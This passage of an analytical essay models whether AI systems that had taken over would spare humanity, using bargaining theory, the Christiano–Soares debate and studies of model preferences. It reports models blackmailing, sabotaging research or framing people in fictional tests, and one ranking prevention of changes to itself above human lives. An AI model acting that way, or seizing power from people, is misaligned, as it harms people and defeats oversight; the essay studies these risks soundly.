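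Better coordination among AI systems could protect people from careless harm. Fishing fleets often overfish a sea that all of them would prefer to keep stocked, because each expects the others to take any fish it leaves. AI systems that could make binding agreements would avoid this. They might also keep promises to people for longer than human governments have kept some of theirs about wildlife.

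Without coordination, each extra system could add to the danger. Freitas-Groff's estimate of extinction risk rose ten- to a hundredfold when he counted every company, patent or publication as a separate AI system with its own independent chance of causing disaster. If each of 50 independent systems had a 1% chance of making the Earth uninhabitable, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real systems would not be independent, since many would share designs and training data, but one system could still be enough to cause disaster, just as the mice died if any one of eight people agreed.

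Coordination within a group harms a species that the group wants to remove. Governments paid bounties that helped wipe out wolves across most of Western Europe and nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. Pests have often survived because people couldn't organize a thorough campaign against them. Whether better coordination among AI systems helped people would therefore depend on what the systems agreed to do. The weaker the systems' concern for people, the more people would benefit if the systems were poorly coordinated.

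### If people could bargain

Grace (2023), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that humans don't trade with ants because nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them a reward. Ants could do much valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks behind walls and chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that food for a million ants would cost about $3 a day, and guesses that for about $5 they would keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People sometimes cite the lack of trade with ants to dismiss the idea that AI systems would trade with humans, but she thinks they mistake the reason for it.

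If people could give ants even a very simple message, both sides would gain a lot. People could offer the ants a plate of honey for leaving the house and warn them that staying would mean poison. AI systems can already talk to people, so the communication barrier that rules out trade with ants would not apply.

The wild honeyguides of northern Mozambique provide some support for her argument. They lead people to bees' nests, the people take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues (2016) found that honey hunters had a 54% chance of finding a nest with a bird's help when they made their traditional call, compared with about 16% when they played other sounds. The birds are much weaker than people, but a shared signal is enough for a regular exchange.

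Speech helps people more clearly than any of the other differences, but it has limits. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people can do eventually, and people would then have less to trade than ants would if ants could talk. People could still offer to move out of the way, but that is a weak bargaining position, and the stronger side would need some reason to keep its word once they had moved. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations, whose negotiators could speak and bargain, and broke a great many of them.

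### Picking the convenient class

Critics of this kind of forecasting say that everyone picks the class that supports what they already believe. A pessimist cites mammoths, an optimist cites pigeons, and they end up arguing about AI itself, as they would have without the animals. Freitas-Groff calls this "reference-class tennis". Both sides can keep finding examples, and either could use Neanderthals, who were closer to us than any ape. Neanderthals disappeared after *Homo sapiens* spread into Europe, but researchers disagree about why, and most people alive today carry some of their DNA.

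Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still shows which estimates are reasonable. Comparing classes also shows what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. In his collection, only the large animals that humans wiped out implied a chance of extinction well above 50%, so anyone with an estimate that high needs to explain why people are more like mammoths than like mammals in general. He concedes that past cases fit a wide range of forecasts.

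This is a good defence of the method, but it works less well once we assume a takeover. Many of his low numbers come from inventions that never threatened anyone's control and from apes that never had any power. An optimist who assumes a takeover can't use those numbers and has to rely on the mammals that humans have left alone.

Suppose someone thinks that people would either be in the way, with the 50% losses of prehistoric large animals, or be neither useful nor in the way, with the 2% losses of mammals since 1500. If *w* is the chance that people would be in the way, the risk of extinction is

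*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 2%.

With *w* at 10%, the risk is about 7%, and with *w* at 90% it is about 45%. The 50% and the 2% come from fossils and the Red List, but *w* can't be estimated from any animal record because it depends on what AI systems would want to do with the Earth. Two people who disagree about the risk can at least find out whether they disagree about *w* or about the animal data. They should each write down a value for *w* before they look up the losses.

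## Modelling a faint preference inside a joint utility function

A group of AI systems, one of which cared slightly about people, might make decisions by adding up its members' preferences, by bargaining, or by following a rule that no member could break. One small example is enough to compare these procedures.

### Five systems and a billionth

Five equally powerful AI systems have agreed to divide everything they will ever reach into equal fifths. Each has its own project and considers twice the resources twice as good. Four are indifferent to people. The fifth, the carer, would give up a millionth of whatever it owned to keep people alive and undisturbed. Sparing people would take a billionth of all resources, drawn equally from the five shares.

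The billionth is close to an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He argued in 2025 that once AI systems had secured power, keeping people physically alive would probably reduce the resources they could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Most of that loss would come from delay, because the universe is expanding and a civilization that sets out later can reach fewer distant galaxies.

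We can score an outcome for each system by the fraction of its resources that it keeps for its own project. If people live, we add a millionth to the score of the system that cares about them.

| | Each of the other four | The carer | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People spared | 0.999999999 | 1.000000999 | 1.000000199 |

The average is higher with people alive, so a group that maximizes it spares them. It would still spare them if doing so took any share of all resources below 0.000001 ÷ 5, or two ten-millionths. That limit is 200 times the share actually needed. The limit would be the same if the carer used only its own fifth of the resources, because a millionth of a fifth is two ten-millionths of the whole.

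More generally, if the carer has a fraction *w* of the total weight and a resource share of *s*, the group will use up to *w* × *s* of its resources to save everyone. If *s* is a millionth and saving everyone takes a billionth, the carer can be far weaker than the others, since it needs only a thousandth of the weight.

### Adding up the scores

The best-known reason for adding scores comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem is about agents who maximize expected utility, which means that they value a gamble at the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three conditions:

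1. Every member of the group ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The group as a whole does so too.
3. If every member considers A at least as good as B, the group does too, and if at least one of them also prefers A, the group prefers A.

When all three hold, the group must rank outcomes by a sum of the form

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*₅*u*₅,

where each *u* is one member's utility and each *w* is a positive weight. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but other economists have since proved the result in several ways.

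Under the third condition, the group must spare people if doing so requires no sacrifice, because four members would be indifferent and the carer would prefer it. If sparing them requires any sacrifice, the outcome depends on the weights, which the theorem does not determine.

We also can't simply give everyone an equal weight, because utilities have no natural scale. As Greaves explains, multiplying all of an agent's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its preferences. If we multiply the carer's scores by 1,000, it still makes the same choices on its own, but the group will now give up almost a millionth for people, as it would if the carer ruled alone. If we divide the carer's scores by 1,000, the group's limit falls to a quarter of a billionth and people die. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* repeats a long-standing criticism of Harsanyi's result, that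 the weights mean nothing apart from the scales they multiply.

One apparently fair solution is to score each member's worst available outcome as 0 and its best as 1. If the only question is whether people live or die, each of the four scores people's death as 1 and their survival as 0, while the carer does the reverse, so death wins by four to one. With only two options, this scale turns the sum into a majority vote, and it no longer matters that the carer has a thousand times more at stake than any of the others.

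Measuring every score in resources, as the example does, preserves differences in how much each member has at stake. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets several other scales similarly, as how much each agent would pay to move from one outcome to another. Another proposal adjusts each member's scores for how widely they vary across the possible outcomes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives an example in which this adjustment selects a compromise that leaves one of two players worse off than with no deal. That player would refuse to take part, so a group that picks its scale first may end up with no agreement.

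Fixed weights also assume that the members agree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) prove that if they don't, the best deal for all of them shifts weight over time towards whoever predicted events better. Suppose the carer thinks there is a 2% chance that people will sabotage a power station, and the other four think there is an 80% chance. If the sabotage happens, the carer's weight falls to a fortieth of each of the others', and the group's limit drops from 200 billionths to about six. All five would accept these terms in advance, because each expects to be right. People would survive one such mistake by the carer, but not a second.

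### Bargaining from a fallback

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution in 1950. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each member would get if the talks failed. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over that point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*₅ − *d*₅),

where each *d* is a member's fallback score. The scale no longer matters, because multiplying one member's scores by 1,000 makes every possible product 1,000 times larger and leaves their order unchanged.

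Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, models a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to remove much of wild nature to end the suffering in it. If they fight, the ecologists have an 80% chance of getting everything they want and the welfarists a 20% chance. But the ecologists care most about large animals and variety, so the welfarists can start by removing insects that the ecologists would hardly miss. On a scale where total victory is worth 100, Nash's bargaining solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting.

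In the five-system example, the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If each system would then keep its fifth and people would die, the four systems other than the carer would each lose a billionth of their resources by sparing people and gain nothing, so they refuse unless the carer compensates them. Measured in billionths of one system's resources, people are worth 1,000 to the carer, and sparing them uses 5 in total, 1 from each system. Nash's solution divides the remaining 995 equally, so each system comes out 199 ahead. The carer therefore has to give each of the others 200 to accept a loss of 1. People survive, but the carer gives away 800, four-fifths of what they are worth to it, when the others lose only 4 in total by sparing them.

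If the alternative is a war that would kill all the people and destroy a tenth of everything, each system gains a tenth of its resources from peace. Sparing people raises the carer's gain by about one part in 100,000 and reduces the gain of each of the other four by one part in 100 million. The product of the five gains rises, so when the systems need an agreement this badly, one member's faint preference is enough for people to survive, even if the systems have no way to compensate each other.

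The carer has this advantage only while the others need the carer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes a three-player game in which Nash's solution gives two players 4.33 each, but they could get 5 each by leaving the third out. Four AI systems that could safely seize the carer's one-fifth share would have a similar reason to make a deal without it. In a milder case, Japan left the whaling commission because it decided it could do better outside the agreement.

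### Changing one assumption at a time

The comfortable margin in the original example depends on each of its assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption and uses the equal-weighted sum unless it lists another rule.

| Change | What happens to people | Closest case in the human record |
|---|---|---|
| None | They live, at a two-hundredth of the most the group would pay | Reserves on land that nobody wants |
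| A race raises the cost to 1% | They die | Egg farmers adopting cages to keep up with competitors |
| The carer puts a fixed value on people, below that of one galaxy | They die | Richer households offering a smaller share of their income |
| Another system wants people altered | They live in an altered form | Wild aurochs replaced by cattle |
| The group votes, with no payments | They die, by four votes to one | Denver's vote against a fur ban |
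| Any member can veto harm | They live, if the cost is below a millionth | The lawsuit over the snail darter |

The share that the systems would have to give up to build around cities might rise to 1% if they were still competing for territory, since a system that did so would lose ground to one that flattened them. That is 50,000 times more than the group would give up. Even if all five systems cared as much as the carer does, they would give up only a millionth, which is 10,000 times too little. Kind egg farmers faced the same competitive pressure from farms that used cages.

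If sparing all eight billion people takes 1% of all resources, concern for the species can save some people when equally strong concern for individuals would save no one. Suppose sparing fewer people takes proportionately less. If the carer values every person equally, sparing each one takes 50,000 times as much as the group will give up for that person, so the group saves nobody. If the carer only wants the species to continue and would be satisfied with 100,000 people, sparing them takes about one eight-millionth of all resources. That is within the group's limit, so 100,000 people live.

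The example also assumes that the only faint preference about people is a kind one. Suppose another system would like to make people permanently cheerful and obedient, and values this at three millionths of its resources. The carer considers this outcome no better than death. Altering people adds six ten-millionths to the average before costs, while leaving them alone adds two ten-millionths, so the group alters them. The carer can't outbid the other system, which values its preferred outcome three times as much.

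Both systems could get what they want if the second one only wanted cheerful, obedient people to exist somewhere. That system could create new people using perhaps another billionth of all resources and leave the existing ones alone. Breeders who wanted docile cattle could have kept some wild aurochs as well, but few people cared enough to set the land aside.

Under majority vote, the four systems that would each gain a billionth of their resources by clearing people away outvote the carer, which would lose nearly a millionth, because only the number of votes on each side counts. If the systems can transfer resources, the carer can get the two extra votes it needs by giving slightly more than a billionth for each. It could also trade votes. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that a small single-issue party holding the balance of power commonly supports the government's major bills in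 return for the policy it cares about most. Similarly, if the other four systems were split evenly over where to build first, the carer could back one pair in return for their votes against clearing people away.

### Vetoes and unbreakable rules

A veto protects people only as far as its holder cares about them. If sparing people means a loss of 1%, the carer's own share of that loss is 10,000 times what people are worth to it, so it would let them die without any pressure from the others. A veto alone raises the largest loss at which people are spared from two ten-millionths to one millionth. If the other systems can compensate the carer for giving up its veto, that limit falls back to two ten-millionths, because above that they gain more from clearing people away than the carer loses.

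The people who sued over the snail darter were in a much stronger position, because they paid almost none of the cost of stopping the dam. Someone who cares only slightly can block a very expensive project if other people bear the loss. For a veto to protect people well, whoever cares about them would likewise have to bear little of the loss from using it.

A fixed constraint is stronger than a veto because no member can waive it. The group still maximizes its sum, but only over outcomes in which people are alive and undisturbed. As long as the rule held, people would survive even if sparing them meant a loss of 1%, or 50%.

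The difficulty is getting the systems to accept the constraint. A group that maximizes the equal-weighted sum would do so only if the expected loss was below two ten-millionths. If the constraint would usually cause no loss but might someday cause a 1% loss, the group would accept it only if its members thought the chance of that loss was below 1 in 50,000. As with the Endangered Species Act, a strict rule is easiest to agree on when nobody foresees a conflict that would cause a large loss.

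A constraint on one system's own conduct would protect people much less. Ord observes that a moral theory can strictly forbid someone to lie without requiring them to do anything about other people's lies. An AI system with a rule of this kind against killing would never kill anyone itself, but it might give up nothing to stop the other four from doing so.

### A share of everything or a fixed price

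The example assumes that the carer's concern grows with its wealth. Suppose the five systems can reach a billion galaxies, so a billionth of all resources is one galaxy, or roughly a hundred billion stars. The carer owns 200 million of these galaxies and would give up a millionth of its share, or 200 galaxies, to save people.

Now suppose that it values people at a fixed amount, equal to a billion stars. That is a hundredth of a galaxy, so it would let people die even if it ruled alone. Yet this system would have looked far kinder than the original carer while each owned only the Solar System, because it would have given up everything it had for people and the original carer would have given up only a millionth.

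One critic answered Greenblatt's 2025 argument with the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She buys only peaches, unless she gets tired of them, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI system could sincerely prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still choose one more galaxy over the people. The critic concluded that caring slightly about people would lead a system to give them a small share of resources only under some further condition, such as a taste for variety or a main goal that matters less as the system gets more of it.

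The analogy assumes that an apple costs about as much as a peach. If apples cost a hundredth of a cent, the shopper would buy one even though she prefers peaches, because it would be worth more to her than the tiny piece of peach she gave up. The carer in the original example has no taste for variety and never tires of its main project, but it still saves people because it values them as much as 200 galaxies and saving them takes only one. The objection succeeds only if the system values people less than the resources needed to save them, which is possible even if those resources are a tiny fraction of the total.

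Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of caring that leads a system to accept small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faces, even after it learns how rich it is. He agreed that vast wealth could swamp a slight preference, and that systems concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep people. But he thought the kind of caring he meant was fairly natural. He suggested that even people with broadly utilitarian views would probably not wipe out an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The critic answered that this describes humans well but fits badly with agents produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results.

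The reply makes Greenblatt's arithmetic valid, but partly by definition, since anyone who spends a billionth of their resources on something must care about it enough to do so. It remains unclear whether AI systems would care in that way. Greenblatt was far from certain, since he put the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%.

Jacobsen and Hanley estimate that households offer about 0.4% more for wildlife with each 1% rise in income, which puts them between the two kinds of caring. Suppose an AI system that owned one star would give up a millionth of it for people, and its wealth then grew to a billion galaxies, or 10²⁰ stars. At the same rate, its offer would grow by a factor of (10²⁰)^0.4 = 10⁸, to 100 stars. It would leave people the Sun, but it would not delay its expansion if that meant losing a galaxy. Household surveys can't be reliably extrapolated across twenty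 powers of ten, but the calculation shows how much could depend on whether the systems can work around people without slowing down.

### Buying what a minority wants

The carer's payments to the other systems are an example of what Ord calls *moral trade*, which is trade made possible by differences in moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares a great deal about farm animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Neither would make the sacrifice just for the other's cause, but each considers the exchange a good deal.

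Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, examines when such trades would let a minority get most of what it wants in a very advanced society. The minority has to own something, so the trades fail if a few agents without its values hold all the power. Everyone must be able to rely on the contracts, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligent systems could make very secure. The majority must be unable to ban whatever the minority wants to buy. A carer that kept its fifth would meet the first condition, but one that lost it in the takeover would have nothing to trade.

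Much also depends on what the minority wants. Suppose the carer wanted as many happy people as possible, without limit, while the other four wanted as much computing as possible. A star's energy can support people or computers. If all stars are equally useful to everyone, the carer gains nothing by trading instead of filling its own fifth of the stars with people. Tomasik makes the same point about one system that wants paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. On average, neither gets more from splitting the universe two to one than from fighting at two-to-one odds, if the fight destroys nothing.

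Agents with unlimited wants can still gain if they want different things from the same resources. One might need planets for metal, while the other needs stars for energy. They might also find a use that satisfies both, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which is Forethought's example. According to the essay, this is unlikely when each side has a precise idea of the best possible use of matter.

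A carer that only wants the people now alive to live as they choose is in a much better position, because granting that takes about a billionth of all resources and more would add nothing. Conservationists who clear rats from a remote island have the same advantage.

Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results depending on when the parties use it. While they are still fairly poor, many of them have wants that a modest amount would satisfy. Once they are rich, those wants are met, and they may be left with a desire for resources that never shrinks. That favours making a deal early. But sparing people would also require the greatest sacrifice early on, so a carer that wanted to keep them safe at little sacrifice would have a reason to wait, and people might not survive the delay.

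Ord sees trust as the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat, which she could check, and that he would not have given it up anyway, which is much harder to check because it concerns something that never happened. The carer would have the same problem. A system with no use for the Earth could claim to have been planning to dismantle it and ask for payment to stop.

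### Threats

Ord also worries that someone who gives animals no moral weight might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. Traders in parts of Asia already do something similar when they catch wild birds and sell them to customers who believe that releasing them is a good deed. Their customers' money pays for the trapping, and some of the birds die before anyone can free them.

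If AI systems can threaten one another, faint concern for people could leave people worse off than no concern at all. Four indifferent systems have no reason to torture anyone. If a fifth system cares about people, any of the four can demand concessions from it by threatening to torture them. If the fifth system gives in, the others have a reason to make the same threat. If it refuses and the other system follows through, people are worse off than if all five had been indifferent and had killed them.

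Forethought considers this a serious weakness in any hopeful account of trade between values. On many moral views, terrible outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size, so a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. Forethought also doubts that every party would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

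Nash's solution offers no protection, because threats can change the disagreement point. In a two-player game in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, both players get 3 if each does the best it can for itself. If they can commit in advance to harmful fallback actions, Nash's solution gives one of them 5.5 and the other 2.75, so the second player would have been better off without bargaining. The paper suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. A carer known to refuse would attract fewer threats, but people would suffer if another system doubted its resolve and tested it.

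## Judging whether AI systems would hold such a preference, and in what form

Every calculation about the five systems assumed that one of them cared slightly about people. The most disputed part of the forecast is whether a real AI system would care at all, and whether people would like the result if it did. Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about both online in 2023. Since then, researchers have run experiments on what AI models choose, and a few people have published estimates of how many humans would survive a takeover.

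### Kindness with many causes

Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weaker agents happen to exist, and he was interested only in tiny amounts of it. Humans have some, and the dispute was over how much one can infer about AI systems from that single case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attributed human kindness to about ten historical accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed them what. They also understood other people partly by feeling what those people felt. An AI system would have a different history, so Yudkowsky, as Christiano read him, thought it had almost no chance of turning out kind.

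Christiano thought that a long list of causes made kindness in AI systems more likely rather than less. If many separate things pushed humans towards kindness, some other set of things would probably push a different kind of mind the same way. Suppose each possible cause has a 5% chance of being present in an AI system, and any one of them would make the system slightly kind. The chance of slight kindness is then 5% with one possible cause, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten independent ones. These numbers are illustrative, but AI training does contain some possible causes. Developers train models to imitate human writing, much of it by kind people, and reward them for behaviour that people like.

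He also argued that selection hardly acts against kindness on this scale. An animal that gives away a trillionth of its food is no more likely to starve, and a model with an equally faint preference would score no worse in training. That seems right, but it also means selection wouldn't create or preserve such a preference. Whether a system had one would depend on side effects of training that nobody can predict yet.

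Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings mostly before humans were clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, but developers keep training an AI system as it gets cleverer. The training could therefore replace any real concern for people with good judgement about when to seem concerned. Christiano answered that this would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage during training, and he agreed that enough such training would remove it. The outcome may therefore depend partly on how often developers reward AI systems for finishing tasks in ways that harm other people.

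### What Soares accepted

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, also from 2023, Soares had no doubt that a completely indifferent system would take the Sun's energy and let the Earth freeze. He argued that it would also have a reason to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. One reader responded to the second point by saying that an advanced civilization could give every person several superintelligent guards, using few resources beyond those needed to keep the person alive. Soares compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car replaced them. The remaining horses are there because some people like having them around.

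He agreed with Christiano that a very small amount of caring could be enough. If an AI system used a trillionth of its resources to give existing people what they want, in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans care about weaker creatures in that way. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead help the fish grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship, because he values wisdom and friendship himself.

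Christiano replied that when creatures hate the help they are offered, normal people try another way to help. He thought an AI system could notice that people don't want to die even if it had no theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant pointed out that a helper who is afraid of doing damage can always leave the weaker side alone.

Soares answered that people might not object in time. They could agree to each change as it came and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He gave the example of teenagers with enough power to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy.

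Human history only partly supports Christiano's reply. Animals can't refuse help in words, so the better test is how people treat weaker people. Doctors and charities usually accept a refusal. But for generations, officials in the United States, Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families. Many of these officials knew the parents objected but believed they were helping.

Soares first guessed that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the chance above 90%. By the end of the exchange, he had moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI system would keep existing people and warp them in some way it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument supported at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of this. He also accepted that telling the public "everyone will die" might mislead them if he thought an AI system could store people's brains and run them later.

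The two men therefore agreed more about whether people would still exist than about whether those people would be recognizable. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares had called it moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling humans, but he did not count an improved copy of humanity as survival.

### Pandas, earwigs and screwworms

Soares and Yudkowsky develop this worry in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and that many people would be glad to get rid of malaria-carrying mosquitoes. Botflies and screwworms grow inside living animals and eat their way out, and people with good enough technology might redesign them to numb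 their victims or live on plants.

The human wish to preserve nature depends on other human tastes, such as a liking for beauty and a dislike of suffering. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that if an AI system wanted to preserve people, its other preferences would shape that wish in the same way. It might, for example, breed people who never felt lonely or had no interest in music.

A companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, adds that even an undistorted wish could go wrong. A system that wanted free people to get what they want might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are Earth's most numerous animals. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as examples, not predictions, and expect that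 a real AI system would never come to care in any of these ways.

The animal record supports the distortion argument better than it first seems to. People have rarely redesigned wild species, but until recently they had almost no means of doing so. Where they did have the means, with dogs, cattle and chickens, they redesigned those animals heavily. Governments in North and Central America have also released sterilized flies for decades to wipe out the screwworm, mainly to protect cattle.

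But those changes served somebody's purpose, usually profit. People who want wolves in Yellowstone mostly want them as they are, including the way they kill elk, so an AI system could also prefer people as they are. The website shows that many kinds of faint caring would be bad for people, but we can't tell how likely each kind is by counting them. Although leaving people alone is only one item on the list, it is simple, requires little knowledge of what people want, and is what most conservationists already do for wolves.

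### Minds that would outrank people

One participant in the 2023 exchange suspected that careful reflection would undermine kindness to existing creatures, because an AI system might find no reason to favour existing minds over better ones it could create. Another writer developed a version of this argument in 2026, starting from the reasons people give for putting themselves above animals.

People usually justify putting humans before pigs by saying that humans are more intelligent, can enjoy art, and have richer lives. An AI system that learned this principle from human writing could favor minds that surpass people as much as people surpass pigs. Such minds might be cleverer and happier, and never fall mentally ill. The system would still give normal answers to every ordinary question, such as whether to save a child or a dog, so nobody would notice the problem in advance. When planning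 the future, it might give people as little weight as engineers give the squirrels in a valley they are going to flood.

Counting all beings above some level equally might not solve the problem. According to the 2026 argument, the system might then fill the universe with as many beings as possible just above that level. The argument's conclusion is that AI systems need a specific commitment to humanity's survival, similar to a nation's commitment to its own people.

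Some evidence suggests that models rank minds by ability. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave AI models a questionnaire on speciesism, and most scored well below the human average. When they had to choose between saving humans and saving animals, though, they favoured humans even more strongly than human adults do. In dilemmas about a human and a chimpanzee with different mental abilities, nearly every model favoured whichever had greater abilities. Models that reason this way have no obvious reason to put a human mind above a more capable one.

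A system that ranks people lower would not necessarily get rid of them. Most adults would save one stranger over a hundred dogs, but they don't kill dogs to make room for more people. The danger comes from a system that aims to create as many of the best minds as it can. In the five-system model, sparing people uses up only one galaxy, but if such a system puts a fixed value on people, that galaxy could hold enough better minds to outweigh them.

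### What models choose on paper

The best-known attempt to measure what AI models value is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a score that predicted the choices. For *N* lives of a given kind, the score usually came close to

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on whose lives they are. Comparing two such curves gives an exchange rate. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models made more consistent choices, and their values were more alike.

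The logarithm may matter more for the forecast than those exchange rates, which got most of the attention. With a logarithm, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 1 to 10. If *b* were zero and the curve held for very large numbers, saving 8,000 people would be worth about two-fifths as much as saving eight billion. A system with that preference would resemble the shoppers who offered about the same amount for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

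The measurements depend on how researchers ask. When someone reran part of the test with reworded questions, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on similar choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The broad order of outcomes barely changed across these five settings, but for the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death there when it was writing the school essay. It didn't do so for any region when it was writing the news article or the Reddit post, or when it had no task.

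A factor of 2.47 is small compared with the millionfold gap between Christiano's millionth and his trillionth. The more serious doubt is whether these choices are related at all to what a model will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told seven models that if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome highly, such as saving animals of a species it favoured, and sometimes it had ranked it low.

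If the models cared about the outcomes, the first kind should have produced better work. Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred that work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since judges preferred the work written with an added plea for more effort 76.8% of the time. They also did worse when the prize was harmful. So the models' rankings were consistent but didn't act as incentives. This is weak evidence about future systems that pursue long-term goals, because nobody had trained these models to care who won a writing competition.

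Other tests have had mixed results. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) offered eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power, and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let twenty models choose between longer and shorter versions of tasks that they then had to do. The models had similar preferences, and the more capable ones had stronger preferences. Both papers are about a model's own situation or work, so they don't show whether a model would give anything up for a person.

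### Paying to spare a pig

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) comes closer to the forecast because it tests whether models will give something up to spare a weaker creature. Nine models harvested corn with tractors in a simulated farm game. When an animal blocked a tractor, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the models didn't run over animals by accident.

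The researchers used two versions of the instructions, one of which didn't mention morality. The other said that the team's score would depend partly on whether it behaved morally, but didn't mention animals or explain what counts as moral. The table shows how often some of the models drove over an animal in their way.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
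| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

In the first version, GPT-5.6 Terra brought in more corn than any other model while killing only three animals, so sparing them took little from its harvest. But it drove over every animal it met when the instructions left out morality. Even when the instructions included morality, adding four lines about how to drive the tractor raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 drove over animals from about 3% to 18%. Sonnet 5's rate also rose with the fuel needed to swerve, from 17% at 1 unit to 39% at 8 units.

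Most of these models spared animals only when their instructions gave them a reason to, which looks more like obedience than concern for the animals themselves. After a takeover, nobody would be instructing AI systems to be moral. However, in the second version the models were told that only crops and teamwork counted, and plenty of kind people run over pedestrians in video games. The victims were also animals, and *Speciesism in AI* suggests that models would give up more for humans.

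All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, some of the restraint in the first column was concern for the farmer.

Results on one test of this kind don't predict results on another well. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested whether models booking holidays would avoid activities that harm animals. Of the four models that took both this test and the tractor test, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the first and worst on the second, a difference that a single score for how much a model cares about animals would hide.

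### How far trained values carry

Developers can try to train kindness into AI systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, did something like this 22% of the time.

Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in situations very similar to the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a *user* who faced a dilemma, worked just as well and improved the model's behaviour on a broader audit more than training on near-copies of the test did. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such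 near-copies, and it almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations.

This gives some support to Christiano's side, because values did carry over from giving advice to taking action. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. The step from a fictional office to power over the whole world is also much larger than any they tested.

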